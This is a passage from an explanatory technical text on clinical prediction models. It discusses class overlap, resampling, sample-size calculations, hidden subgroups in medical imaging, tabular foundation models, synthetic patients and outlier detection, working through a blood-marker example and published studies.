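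The weighted average assumes that everyone with a given diagnosis has the same risk, whatever their age or other findings. When that assumption is badly wrong, the average can be more misleading than a well-chosen label. The argument is also purely mathematical, so trials are needed to find out whether clinicians make better decisions when they see probabilities.

### Counting the neighbours that disagree

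In the example, overlap is easy to see because many patients share exactly the same measurement. This rarely happens in larger tables. *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity* (Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier, 2014) examined more than 190,000 records and found only 204 that belonged to a rarer class and had the same features as a record with another label. Researchers therefore have to estimate overlap from patients whose measurements are similar but not identical.

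The simplest measure, which Smith and his co-authors call k-disagreeing neighbours (kDN), is the share of a record's k nearest neighbours that have a different label. For example, suppose a patient with a raised marker deteriorated. If two of the five patients closest to her in marker, age and blood pressure also deteriorated and three stayed well, her kDN is 3/5, or 0.6. The features need a common scale first, or the one with the largest numbers dominates the distances.

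If the neighbours differ only in the marker, the average values in the example are roughly these:

| Patients | True risk | Average kDN |
|---|---|---|
| Raised marker, deteriorated | 40% | 0.60 |
| Raised marker, stayed well | 40% | 0.40 |
| Normal marker, deteriorated | 1% | 0.99 |
| Normal marker, stayed well | 1% | 0.01 |
| Very low marker, with k = 5 | 100% | 0.40 |

The eight patients who deteriorated despite a normal marker have the highest scores, and a healthy patient with a wrong label would score just as high. The score has another weakness in the very low group, where each patient has only three others like her, so two of her five neighbours come from the normal group and almost certainly stayed well. Her score of 0.4 is the same as that of a typical patient in the raised group who stayed well, but it results from too few records rather than overlap.

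Other measures count how often neighbouring records belong to different classes. *When Data Quality Issues Collide* (Dapaah and Grabowski, 2025), a study of software rather than patients, joins all the records into a tree with the shortest possible total length and calculates the share of links that connect different classes. With a single feature, this tree is a line of patients in order of their values. If the exact marker values within each group are unrelated to outcome, about 86 of the 179 links (48%) within the raised group connect patients with different outcomes. Across the whole dataset, only about 10% of links do, so an overall average shows little about where the overlap is.

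Such averages also depend on how common the outcome is. If 5% of patients have the event and the features carry no information about it, only about 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of the links will connect patients with different outcomes. Total overlap in a dataset with a rare outcome can therefore look milder than partial overlap in a balanced one.

### How much of the difficulty comes from overlap

Smith and colleagues studied why some records are hard to classify. To measure each record's instance hardness, meaning how likely it is to be misclassified, they ran nine common algorithms on 64 datasets, repeatedly training on nine tenths of the records and testing on the rest. They found that 17.5% of the records were misclassified by at least half of the algorithms, and 2.3% by all nine.

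They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between hardness and its possible causes. The correlation was 0.83 for kDN and 0.52 for the rarity of the record's class. The first figure may be high partly because three of the nine algorithms also use a record's neighbours to classify it. But kDN was as closely related to the errors of a neural network (0.67) as to those of a method that takes a vote among the five nearest neighbours (0.65). A more serious objection is that kDN also rises with label noise, so the study can't show how much of the overlap it reports is due to wrong labels.

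Records from rarer classes had an average hardness of 0.41, compared with 0.16 for those from the largest class. Smith and colleagues conclude that rarity makes already difficult records harder to classify. They compare two records from a chess dataset, each with 64% of its neighbours in a different class. The algorithms misclassified the one from the largest class 24% of the time and the one from a smaller class 49% of the time.

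The same nine algorithms performed much better on some medical datasets than on others. Average hardness was 0.06 on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which describe the cells of a breast mass, and 0.31 on the Pima diabetes data, which contain eight routine measurements such as glucose and body mass index. The cell characteristics evidently separate malignant from benign masses much better than the routine measurements separate women with diabetes from women without it.

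Newer algorithms have the same problem. *TABRELIBENCH* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 methods on 160 classification datasets from many fields. Eleven of the methods were tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new table without further training. The study compared the median score of the 16 methods on each dataset with properties of the training data. Accuracy was most strongly associated with disagreement among neighbours (rank correlation −0.78). Among the foundation models, most of the variation in accuracy came from the datasets rather than from the choice of model.

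The figure of −0.78 probably exaggerates the effect of overlap, because when one class is very common, neighbours tend to agree and accuracy tends to be high even if the features are useless. The correlation with calibration error, 0.64, is harder to explain this way. A model can be perfectly calibrated despite overlap, as it is if it gives everyone in the raised group a risk of 40%. But overlap requires the model to estimate a proportion, which it can get wrong, whereas nearly all estimates are close to 0% or 100% and nearly all are right when the classes separate cleanly. Zhao and colleagues also found that larger training sets went with smaller calibration errors but were only weakly associated with accuracy. The raised group would show the same pattern.

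### Overlap alongside other defects

Defects can also alter one another's effects. The largest study of this that covers overlap comes from software engineering, where each record is a program module and the label is whether it contained a bug. Dapaah and Grabowski measured overlap, class imbalance, outliers, irrelevant features and noisy feature values in 374 such datasets, then fitted a model relating these measurements to the performance of five algorithms. Overlap had the most influence on three of the algorithms, class imbalance on a neural network, and noisy feature values on naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method.

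Performance began to fall when about 20% of the links in the tree connected different classes. A hospital should not adopt this figure as a limit, because it comes from software, with every algorithm on its default settings. Also, if an outcome affects 5% of patients, the share of links connecting different classes would stay below 20% even if the features were useless for predicting it.

The more useful lesson for medicine is that measuring one defect and ignoring the others can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. The support vector machine seemed to do slightly better as overlap increased, but when Dapaah and Grabowski divided the datasets by their level of noise, they found that the good results came from datasets with high overlap and little noise in the features. Outliers seemed to help decision trees, but only where few features were irrelevant.

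### Changing the mix of patients

Researchers often respond to low sensitivity by resampling, which changes the proportions of the two classes in the training data. Random undersampling discards patients without the event until the classes are equal in size, and random oversampling duplicates patients with the event. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates synthetic patients, each at a random point on the line between a patient with the event and one of that patient's nearest neighbours who also had it.

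In the blood-marker example, undersampling would keep all 100 patients who deteriorated and a random 100 of the 900 who did not. The average result is:

| Marker | True risk | Risk after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 8.3% |
| Raised | 40% | 85.7% |
| High or very low | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 50%, a model trained on the balanced data flags the raised group, and sensitivity rises from 20% to 92%. Leaving the data alone and lowering the threshold to 10% would have exactly the same effect. Balancing multiplies everyone's odds by nine, because nine patients stayed well for each one who deteriorated. It therefore also counts one miss as being as bad as nine false alarms, a ratio that nobody chose. In a hospital where 1% of patients deteriorate, the same procedure would count one miss as being as bad as 99 false alarms.

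Some methods concentrate on the region of overlap. *Overlap-based Undersampling Method for Classification of Imbalanced Medical Datasets* (Vuttipittayamongkol and Elyan, 2020) describes one that finds the nearest neighbours of every patient with the disease and removes any healthy patient who is a neighbour of more than one of them. It then repeats the search from the removed patients. On the Wisconsin data, this raised the sensitivity of a random forest from 94% to 99%, but lowered specificity, the share of healthy patients the model does not flag, from 97% to 93%. In a set of heart disease records, sensitivity rose from 33% to 100%, but these percentages correspond to a test set with only three patients who had the disease.

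Vuttipittayamongkol and Elyan's results for lung cancer surgery show how little resampling can help when overlap is severe. The task was to predict which patients would die within a year. Without resampling, the random forest identified none of those who died. With their resampling method, sensitivity was 95% and specificity 6%, about the same as flagging 94% of patients at random. SMOTE, with a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 89%, was also no better than random flagging, so the features probably contained very little information about survival. They compared their method only with other forms of resampling, not with a lower decision threshold.

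Van den Goorbergh and colleagues did make that comparison, using logistic regression models trained on data from women with an ovarian tumour, 19% of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 50%, the model trained on the original data had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. Resampling changed these to roughly 70–75% and 75–78%, and so did lowering the original model's threshold to 19%. Unlike lowering the threshold, resampling made the models overestimate the odds of cancer about fourfold, which is close to the 4.2 benign tumours for each malignant one in the training data. At thresholds of 30% or more, using the models trained on resampled data was worse than operating on nobody, once the harm of unnecessary treatment was counted.

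They also simulated 24 situations, running each 2,000 times. They measured ranking with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the event than to a random patient without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Resampling never improved the median AUC. When only 1% of patients had the event, resampling inflated the predicted odds of the event at least 90-fold. Simply correcting the average risk removed most of the inflation, but models trained with SMOTE still gave risks that were too extreme.

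Effects in real data may be larger or smaller than in simulations, so Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients and a range of algorithms. The AUC typically changed by 0.01 or less, usually for the worse, and the predicted risks moved further from the outcomes. For undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people, oversampling left one model's AUC at 0.83 but inflated the predicted odds about 26-fold. The only clear gain was in predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but made the predicted risks much less accurate. Andersen and colleagues also cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which standard recalibration could not fully correct the predicted risks.

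The clinical comparison only tested resampling to equal class sizes, and less extreme ratios might do less harm. But the case for balancing data by default is weak, because lowering the classification threshold usually gives the same sensitivity and keeps the predicted risks usable for a hospital that weighs missed cases differently.

SMOTE can also create synthetic patients where there are no real ones. With five neighbours, it would connect the patients with very low marker values in the example to those who deteriorated despite a normal marker, and would fill the gap between the two groups with synthetic patients labelled as deteriorating. Andersen and colleagues warn that, with more features, SMOTE can produce combinations of laboratory values that no real patient could have.

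### Cases that both networks and dermatologists get wrong

When several algorithms fail on the same patient, the case may be truly ambiguous, or the algorithms may share a weakness. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, tried to tell these explanations apart using dermatoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of skin lesions. They trained five types of neural network to distinguish eight diagnoses. All five misclassified the same 823 images. If their errors were unrelated, they would be expected to share no more than about three. But the networks had learned from the same photographs, so they could still have shared a weakness.

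Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly, without knowing which were which:

| | Difficult images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 29.6% | 66.2% |
| Agreement with the recorded diagnosis (Cohen's kappa) | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Agreement among the dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.275 | 0.456 |

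Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main explanation. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 difficult images, and a pathologist had examined the tissue for 245 of them. Poor photographs explain part of the failure. The dermatologists found 18 of the 270 images too blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose, and such images were more common in the difficult group.

The difficult images included 58 melanomas with a majority diagnosis. All five networks missed every one, but the dermatologists recognised 31. The dermatologists also called many harmless lesions melanoma, so they may have got some of the 31 right more out of caution than because of anything visible in the image. Even so, at least some of the networks' seemingly irreducible errors probably arose because they failed to use information in the images. Agreement among algorithms therefore gives only an upper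 estimate of the true overlap.

### Why overlap needs new information

The lesions overlap in the photographs, but the pathologists who supplied most of the traceable labels could tell them apart because they examined tissue under a microscope. Any overlap that is not merely the result of wrong labels likewise depends on what was recorded about each patient. More patients, a different algorithm or a different mix of classes can change the estimate of p(x) but not p(x) itself. Only additional information about each patient can divide a group with a 40% risk into groups with higher and lower risks.

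A second photograph to replace a blurred one could provide this information without an expensive test. So could the exact value of a marker that the hospital had recorded only as "raised", or six more hours of observation if the prediction can wait.

How much a new feature helps depends on how it divides the group. Suppose that a second blood test is positive in half of the 180 patients with a raised marker:

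| Second test | Result | Patients | Deteriorated | Risk | Errors of the most accurate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Positive | 90 | 60 | 67% | 30 |
| Informative | Negative | 90 | 12 | 13% | 12 |
| Weak | Positive | 90 | 40 | 44% | 40 |
| Weak | Negative | 90 | 32 | 36% | 32 |

The informative test reduces the errors in this group from 72 to 42. The weak test improves the risk estimates slightly, but the risk is still below 50% in both of its groups, so the most accurate rule still flags nobody and makes 72 errors. At a threshold of 40%, the weak test would change decisions, because one group's risk is above the threshold and the other's is below it.

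Adding clinically relevant information does not guarantee higher accuracy. Age, sex and the site of the lesion all affect how common different skin diseases are, but accuracy hardly changed when Cino and colleagues gave a second model this information together with the networks' outputs. They had even filled in missing values with the most common value for the patient's true diagnosis, which should have made the added features look more useful than they were.

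Andersen and colleagues had more success with one of their ten datasets, which covered 4,407 patients with new chest pain. A model based on age, sex, type of pain and other risk factors had an AUC of 0.76 for blocked coronary arteries, and none of the three forms of resampling improved it. Adding a polygenic score, which sums the effects of many genetic variants on the risk of coronary disease, raised the AUC to 0.81.

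Even a useful feature leaves fewer patients for estimating each risk. The 90 patients who were positive on the informative test had a 67% risk, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 76%. The interval is 20 percentage points wide, compared with 14 for the whole raised group.

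## How many patients are enough, and of which kinds?

A dataset can be too small for the whole model to be reliable, or it can be large and still contain almost no patients of a particular kind. In the example, only four of the hospital's 1,000 records are for patients with a very low value of the blood marker, even though 1,000 sounds like plenty for a rule based on one marker. Most published sample-size rules deal with the size of the whole dataset, so a hospital can satisfy them all and still have very little data on a rare group.

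### Enough for the model as a whole

With few patients, an algorithm easily fits chance patterns as if they were real. This overfitting makes predictions too extreme, so high risks come out too high and low risks too low. To guard against it, researchers traditionally required at least ten patients with the predicted event for each parameter, meaning each number in the formula that must be estimated from the data. A straight-line effect of age takes one parameter, and a tumour grade with three levels takes two.

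Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, replace this rule with four calculations. For a yes-or-no outcome, the dataset should be large enough to:

- estimate the overall share of patients with the event to within five percentage points, which takes 385 patients if half of them have it and 139 if a tenth do;
- keep the average error in the predicted risks small (for an error of five percentage points, ten parameters and an event rate of 30%, this takes 461 patients);
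- keep overfitting to about 10%;
- keep the model's apparent fit, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, within 0.05 of its real fit.

The largest of the four numbers is the minimum sample size. In both of their clinical examples with an event to predict, the limit on overfitting demands the most patients. *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression* (2026) gives the formula for it:

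n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

P is the number of parameters considered, including any that the developers later drop. S is the shrinkage factor, which describes how far the predictions must be pulled back towards the average. If S is 0.9 and the model gives one patient nine times the odds of another, the real ratio is about seven. R² is the Cox-Snell measure of how much of the variation in the outcome the model explains. Its maximum is well below 1 for rare outcomes (0.33 if 5% of patients have the event), so a good model can have a low R².

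With 20 parameters, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.1, R²/S is 0.111. The logarithm of 1 − 0.111 is −0.1178, and multiplying it by −0.1 gives 0.01178. Dividing 20 by that gives 1,698 patients.

The formula contains no fixed number of events, and the number it implies varies a great deal:

| Prediction | Parameters | R² | Patients by the formula | Events per parameter | Patients by the rule of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
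| Event in 30% of patients | 20 | 0.1 | 1,698 | 25.5 | 667 |
| Pre-eclampsia, 5% of pregnancies | 30 | 0.05 | 5,249 | 8.75 | 6,000 |
| Recurrent blood clot within two years | 30 | 0.051 | 5,143 | 23.1 | about 2,230 |

The rule of ten gives too few patients in two of these cases and slightly too many in the other. It came mainly from simulations in the 1990s that dealt more with the estimated effect of each predictor than with the accuracy of the predicted risks. A weakness of the newer formula is that developers have to guess R² before they have a model. Halving R² roughly doubles the number of patients needed, so Riley and his co-authors recommend a low guess.

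They also warn that random forests and neural networks may need more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression, because these methods search through far more possible patterns. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) offers a calculation for any method. Developers start from a plausible "true" model, simulate thousands of datasets of a given size, train a model on each and measure how far it falls short of the true one. They can then choose a size that gives, for example, a 90% chance of a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. The slope is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too modest. The 2020 formula aims only for an average slope of about 0.9, and a model trained on an individual dataset can have a much worse slope.

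In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) tested calibration on simulated patients whose true risks were known. In the main scenarios, with eight predictors, the 2020 criteria required between 323 and 1,845 patients. With 3,000 patients, penalised logistic regression gave a well-calibrated model in about three quarters of the datasets when 10% of patients had the event, and in at most half when 3% did. The standard was strict, since the average risk, the calibration intercept and the slope all had to be close to their ideal values. At an event rate of 10%, the typical gap between predicted and true risk was less than one percentage point, which would matter mainly to patients near a treatment threshold.

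### What one patient's risk is based on

A model can be accurate on average even when its risk estimate for an individual depends heavily on which patients were in the training data. *The Impact of Sample Size on AI Prediction Models*, HealthManagement.org's June 2025 summary of a paper in The Lancet Digital Health, describes predictions from small datasets as too unstable to support clinical decisions. It also reports that calibration varies widely, especially for random forests, and that using a poorly calibrated model to decide whom to treat can be worse than treating everyone or no one. The summary gives no figures.

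Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, trained the same kind of model to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, once on 40,830 patients and once on a random 500 of them, 35 of whom had died. They used the bootstrap to see how stable the predictions were. This meant drawing a new sample of the same size from the training patients, allowing repeats, then retraining the model and recording the new risks. They did this 10,000 times. The model trained on 500 patients gave one patient a risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% would not know that the data were compatible with both a fairly low risk and a very high one.

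Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, convert this instability into a number of patients. If N similar patients each have risk p, the share of them who have the event varies by chance with a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Setting this equal to the variance of the model's prediction and solving for N gives

N = p(1 − p) / variance of the predicted risk

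A predicted risk of 10% with a standard error of three percentage points is therefore as uncertain as the average outcome of 100 similar patients. Thomassen and colleagues calculated N for five models trained on 23,034 of the heart attack patients:

| Model | Median N | Lowest N |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net (penalised logistic regression) | 1,930 | 59 |
| XGBoost | 353 | 3 |
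| Neural network | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 |

On patients from other countries, all five models had an AUC of 0.82 or 0.83, so the usual test would hardly have distinguished them. The random forest ran on default settings, and careful tuning might have made it more stable. But even logistic regression based its risk estimate for at least one patient on the equivalent of only 12 people.

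A high effective sample size is reassuring only if the model has the right shape, an assumption that Thomassen and colleagues state in their definition. The assumption fails badly in the blood-marker example if the four levels are numbered from 1 to 4. Logistic regression then gives the four patients with very low values a risk of about 0.06%, although all four deteriorated. The effective sample size for that prediction is about 6,000, even though the hospital has only 1,000 records, because the fitted curve's certainty there comes from the other groups.

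### Four patients or forty

The example hospital has far more records than the four criteria require. A model with a separate risk for each marker level has three parameters beyond the average and an R² of about 0.27, so the most demanding criterion requires 139 patients. But a hospital with 139 records would probably have no patient with a very low marker.

The uncertainty about that group depends on its own size. If the true risk is q, the chance that all n patients deteriorate is qⁿ. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the risk at which this chance is 2.5%, or 0.025^(1/n):

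| Very low patients, all of whom deteriorated | Records needed to find them | 95% interval for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 40–100% |
| 10 | 2,500 | 69–100% |
| 40 | 10,000 | 91–100% |
| 100 | 25,000 | 96–100% |

Ten times as much data makes a vague estimate fairly precise, but each new patient in the raised group would still have a 40% risk.

The number of patients needed also depends on the decision. If the hospital flags everyone with a risk above 10%, four patients are enough to justify flagging the very low group, because even the bottom of the interval is 40%. The model gets these patients wrong, despite having enough records for this decision, because it merges them with others or extends a curve to them. If all four had stayed well, the interval would run from 0% to 60%, and the hospital could not justify leaving such patients unflagged. To bring the top of the interval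 below 10%, it would need 36 patients with no events, which means about 9,000 records at the usual rate.

A hospital that seeks out these patients needs far fewer records. Thirty-six from a specialist unit would be enough if the unit does not select patients who are unusually ill or well. When a model has several predictors, the rare group may be patients with an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as young patients with a high heart rate and a normal temperature. Riley and colleagues note that predictions are most uncertain for such rare combinations. They also cite a model of emergency care use after chemotherapy whose predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for the other ethnic groups.

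### Good scores that hide a failing subgroup

The rare group is easy to find in a table with one marker, but in images it may not have a label, because the people who built the dataset never recorded what distinguishes it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subgroups within a class. A model can fail in one of these subgroups and still have an excellent average score.

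Their most worrying example is pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain. The researchers examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist looking through its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, so the team labelled the test images accordingly:

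| Pneumothorax cases in the test set | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | – |
| With a chest drain (80%) | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain (20%) | 0.77 | 60% |

The network had probably learned to recognise the drain, at least in part. It therefore did better on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated than on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. More X-rays from the same source would contain the same proportion of drains, so the shortcut would still work in most cases.

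The second example is a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the subtle ones. Neck fractures made up 13% of the 643 fractures but about seven of the roughly 12 that the network missed. Rare subgroups are also hard to evaluate, not just to learn. The test set contained only 38 subtle fractures, so the 95% interval for sensitivity in that group runs from about 75% to 97%.

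A network can also do worse on a common condition than on a rarer one. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", metal hardware appeared in 11% of the abnormal cases, and the network detected it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease was much more common, at 43%, but the AUC was only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and only 60% of these cases were originally labelled abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider this failure unlikely to harm anyone, since joint degeneration is seldom urgent.

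They compare three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can list and label them in advance, but may leave out an important one. An auditor can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may overlook a rare pattern. An algorithm can group images that the network represents in similar ways and compare error rates between the groups. In the pneumothorax data, the algorithm produced one group with many errors, where 17% of images showed a drain, and one with few errors, where 84% did. In the limb X-rays, it did not separate the subgroups usefully.

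Developers can also train a network to do better on the group where it performs worst, but the standard methods require each patient's group label, or at least a good approximation of it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that hospitals often lack the information needed to define the relevant groups, so the problem remains in current imaging systems.

### Models trained in advance on simulated tables

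Tabular foundation models, the pretrained networks in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, seem to make small datasets more workable. Their developers train them on millions of simulated tables, so the models in effect combine the hospital's own records with general patterns in how features and outcomes tend to be related.

Ebrahim's simulation compared three recent models of this type, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with penalised logistic regression. In most of the 48 main scenarios, they were about as well calibrated as logistic regression. The clearest gain came with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. In the simplest of these scenarios, logistic regression had a typical calibration slope of 0.53, so a ninefold difference in predicted odds corresponded to a real difference of about threefold. TabPFN-3.5's predicted risks were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points closer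 to the truth than logistic regression's, a useful improvement when the average risk is 3%. Across 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios, the pretrained models were clearly better in 25–38%, mostly those with few patients and many predictors, and clearly worse in none.

The advantage disappears as the amount of data grows. In a stroke trial, TabPFN-3.5's calibration error for death within 14 days was 2.4 percentage points lower than logistic regression's with 200 training patients, but practically the same with 3,000. TabICLv2 did worse than logistic regression in some of the large simulated datasets, largely because of a default setting that makes its predictions more extreme. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an earlier version, TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than XGBoost on diabetes and heart disease data, but lower on two large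 intensive-care databases, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792).

None of these tests covered a region with no patients. There, a model can base its prediction only on its general expectations and on patients elsewhere in the table. It may learn from simulated tables that risks usually change smoothly, but those tables contain no information about whether a very low value of this particular marker is dangerous. If most simulated relationships rise or fall steadily, the model could make the same mistake as logistic regression.

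When the event rate in Ebrahim's real datasets differed between the training patients and the new ones, as in a sepsis dataset where it rose from 4.9% to 19%, the predicted risks were far off for every model, pretrained or not. Adjusting the predictions using data from 500 patients in the new population removed most of the error.

### Synthetic patients

A generator is a model that learns from real records and produces artificial ones. Suppose the hospital trains one on the records of its four very low patients and uses it to produce 36 artificial ones. If the generator copies the pattern perfectly, all 40 records will show deterioration, and a standard calculation will give a 95% interval of 91–100%. But the hospital still has data from only four real patients, so the correct interval is still 40–100%.

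*Validated Synthetic Patient Generation for Small Longitudinal Cohorts* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with real data on blood clotting in pregnancy. Its generator produced artificial patients for groups too small to analyse separately, including women with polycystic ovary syndrome and women who developed pre-eclampsia. These patients preserved the average differences between the groups, though less reliably for measurements that varied widely within the smallest groups. The study recommends using them to explore ideas and test software, but not to increase the effective number of patients.

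Generators can also distort the mix of patients. *MedEqualizer* (2025) trained three of them on the same intensive-care database and compared their output with the original data. CTGAN produced far too few white patients who survived, especially older women, while HealthGAN represented them almost adequately. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, point out that users generally cannot know which properties of the original data a generator has preserved. They conclude that synthetic data are poorly suited to many of their existing and proposed uses.

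Two studies nevertheless found that artificial data clearly helped with rare groups. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), a model estimated age from ultrasound images of the carotid artery, but the dataset contained too few people aged 44 or under, or 60 or over. Adding artificial images for those ages improved the estimates in both groups. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) used written case histories. Real ones covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and adding artificial ones raised this to about 33%. Diagnosis improved most for diseases with no real cases in the training data.

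The likely explanation is that these generators supplied information from outside the dataset. A general-purpose image generator has been trained on many pictures besides the hospital's own, and a written case history can draw on existing medical knowledge about a disease. A generator trained only on the hospital's table has no outside information to add.

Outside knowledge would help with the very low group if someone had already established that such values are dangerous. If the generator were instead built on the assumption that low values are safe, it would produce healthy artificial patients with very low values, and training on them would make the model more confident in its mistake. The model would then appear correct when tested on more artificial patients from the same generator. The ultrasound study avoided this problem by adding artificial images only to the training data and using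 real people to test whether those images had helped.

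## Is an outlier an error or a rare patient?

The example hospital most needs more records of patients like the four with very low marker values, but a routine cleaning step could delete the ones it has. If an analyst trimmed the lowest 0.5% of marker values to guard against typing errors, the trim would remove five of the 1,000 records, including all four of these. Whether that is sensible or a serious mistake depends on how the values arose.

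### Where extreme values come from

Some outliers are entry errors. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* gives the example of blood pressures of 9 and 16,000, which a program can correct to 90 and 160, and of 3,000, which makes no sense wherever the decimal point goes. Even the correction to 90 is partly a guess, because a 9 could also be a 95 that lost its last digit. Staff also type values into the wrong field. *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data* found heart failure patients whose recorded weight in kilograms was greater than their height in centimetres, in some cases probably because someone had swapped the two numbers. Implausible body mass indexes pointed to 196 probable errors, or 0.13% of visit records.

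In a faulty measurement, the record matches the device's reading, but the device measured the wrong thing. Thermometers in a Boston hospital study, *Fever Incidence Is Much Lower in the Morning than the Evening*, logged every reading automatically, including those taken while they pointed at floors and walls. The researchers dropped all 13,137 readings below 35 °C, 11.4% of the total. Doctors also use 35 °C as the threshold for hypothermia, so the filter would also have removed readings from any patients with hypothermia. That matters little in a study of fever, but it would make the data useless for training a model to recognise hypothermia.

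Other records are accurate but don't belong in the dataset, such as a side view in a collection of frontal chest X-rays. Some extreme values are correct because the patient has an enormous spleen or severe obesity.

Many errors, however, are not extreme values, so a search for outliers will miss them. *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* estimated that, in 4.4 million sets of vital signs from Oxford hospitals, staff had wrongly recorded 11.3% of temperatures as exactly 36.0 °C.

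### How one extreme value moves a model

Suppose six patients have temperatures of 36.5, 36.8, 37.0, 37.2, 37.5 and 37.0 °C, and their heart rates rise by exactly ten beats a minute per degree, from 70 to 80. Linear regression finds that slope. If a nurse enters the last temperature in Fahrenheit, as 98.6, the slope falls from 10 to 0.002, and the predicted heart rate at 39 °C falls from 95 to 75.

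One record can do this because regression minimises the sum of the squared errors. The correct line would predict a heart rate of 691 for a patient recorded at 98.6 °C, whose real rate is 75. The error is 616 beats, or about 380,000 when squared. A flat line at 75 fits this patient perfectly and misses the others by at most five beats, for a total squared error of 58. Logistic regression penalises large errors less steeply, but it also multiplies each value by a coefficient, so 98.6 counts as more than 60 degrees of fever.

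A decision tree uses only whether a temperature is above a cut-off, such as 38 °C. A normal reading of 98.6 °F recorded as Celsius goes into the same branch as 38.5 and has no more influence there. The tree still puts a patient without fever among the feverish, which hardly matters in a branch of 500 patients but does in a branch of five. Trees that predict a quantity, such as length of stay, average the outcomes in each branch, so an extreme outcome can still distort them.

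### Why the usual score misses the error

The ordinary way to find an outlier is the z-score, the distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation. Analysts commonly flag values beyond 3. The six recorded temperatures (36.5, 36.8, 37.0, 37.2, 37.5 and 98.6) have a mean of 47.3 and a standard deviation of 25.1, so the z-score of the error is

(98.6 − 47.3) / 25.1 = 2.04

The error passes the z-score test because it inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. A bigger error would also pass, because no z-score among n values can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.04 for six values (Statistics By Jim, a teaching site). A z-score above 3 requires at least 11 values.

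Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, recommend a version based on medians. The median temperature is 37.1. The distances from it are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 61.5, and their median is 0.35. The score is

0.6745 × (98.6 − 37.1) / 0.35 = 118.5

The constant puts the score on roughly the same scale as a z-score when the data follow a bell curve. The suggested cut-off is 3.5. But if the sixth patient really had a fever of 39.5 °C, her score would be 4.6 and the method would flag her too.

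### Limits, random cuts and local density

Plausibility limits are the simplest alternative. Someone decides in advance which values are believable, and a program flags the rest. Some hospital software refuses temperatures above 45 °C at entry, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, while other software accepts any number. A limit of 45 °C catches a Fahrenheit reading of 98.6 entered as Celsius but still accepts a real fever.

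Limits on plausible values miss any error that falls within them. In children's records at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, *Body weight and height data in electronic medical records of children* found error rates of 0.4–1.0%, depending on age. Removing implausible values still left error rates of 0.1–0.6%. Limits can also remove correct measurements. *The Patient Outcomes Research To Advance Learning (PORTAL) Network*, a study of adult obesity, discarded all heights under four feet, although some adults with dwarfism are that short.

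An isolation forest needs no limits. It works as follows:

1. Pick a feature at random, and cut the data at a random point between its lowest and highest values.
2. Keep cutting each part in the same way until every record is alone.
3. Count the cuts it took to isolate each record, and average the count over many such trees.
4. Convert the average, h, into a score, s = 2^(−h/c), where c is the average number of cuts expected for a dataset of that size.

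Scores close to 1 suggest an anomaly. In the temperature example, 98% of first cuts fall in the gap between 37.5 and 98.6 and isolate the error.

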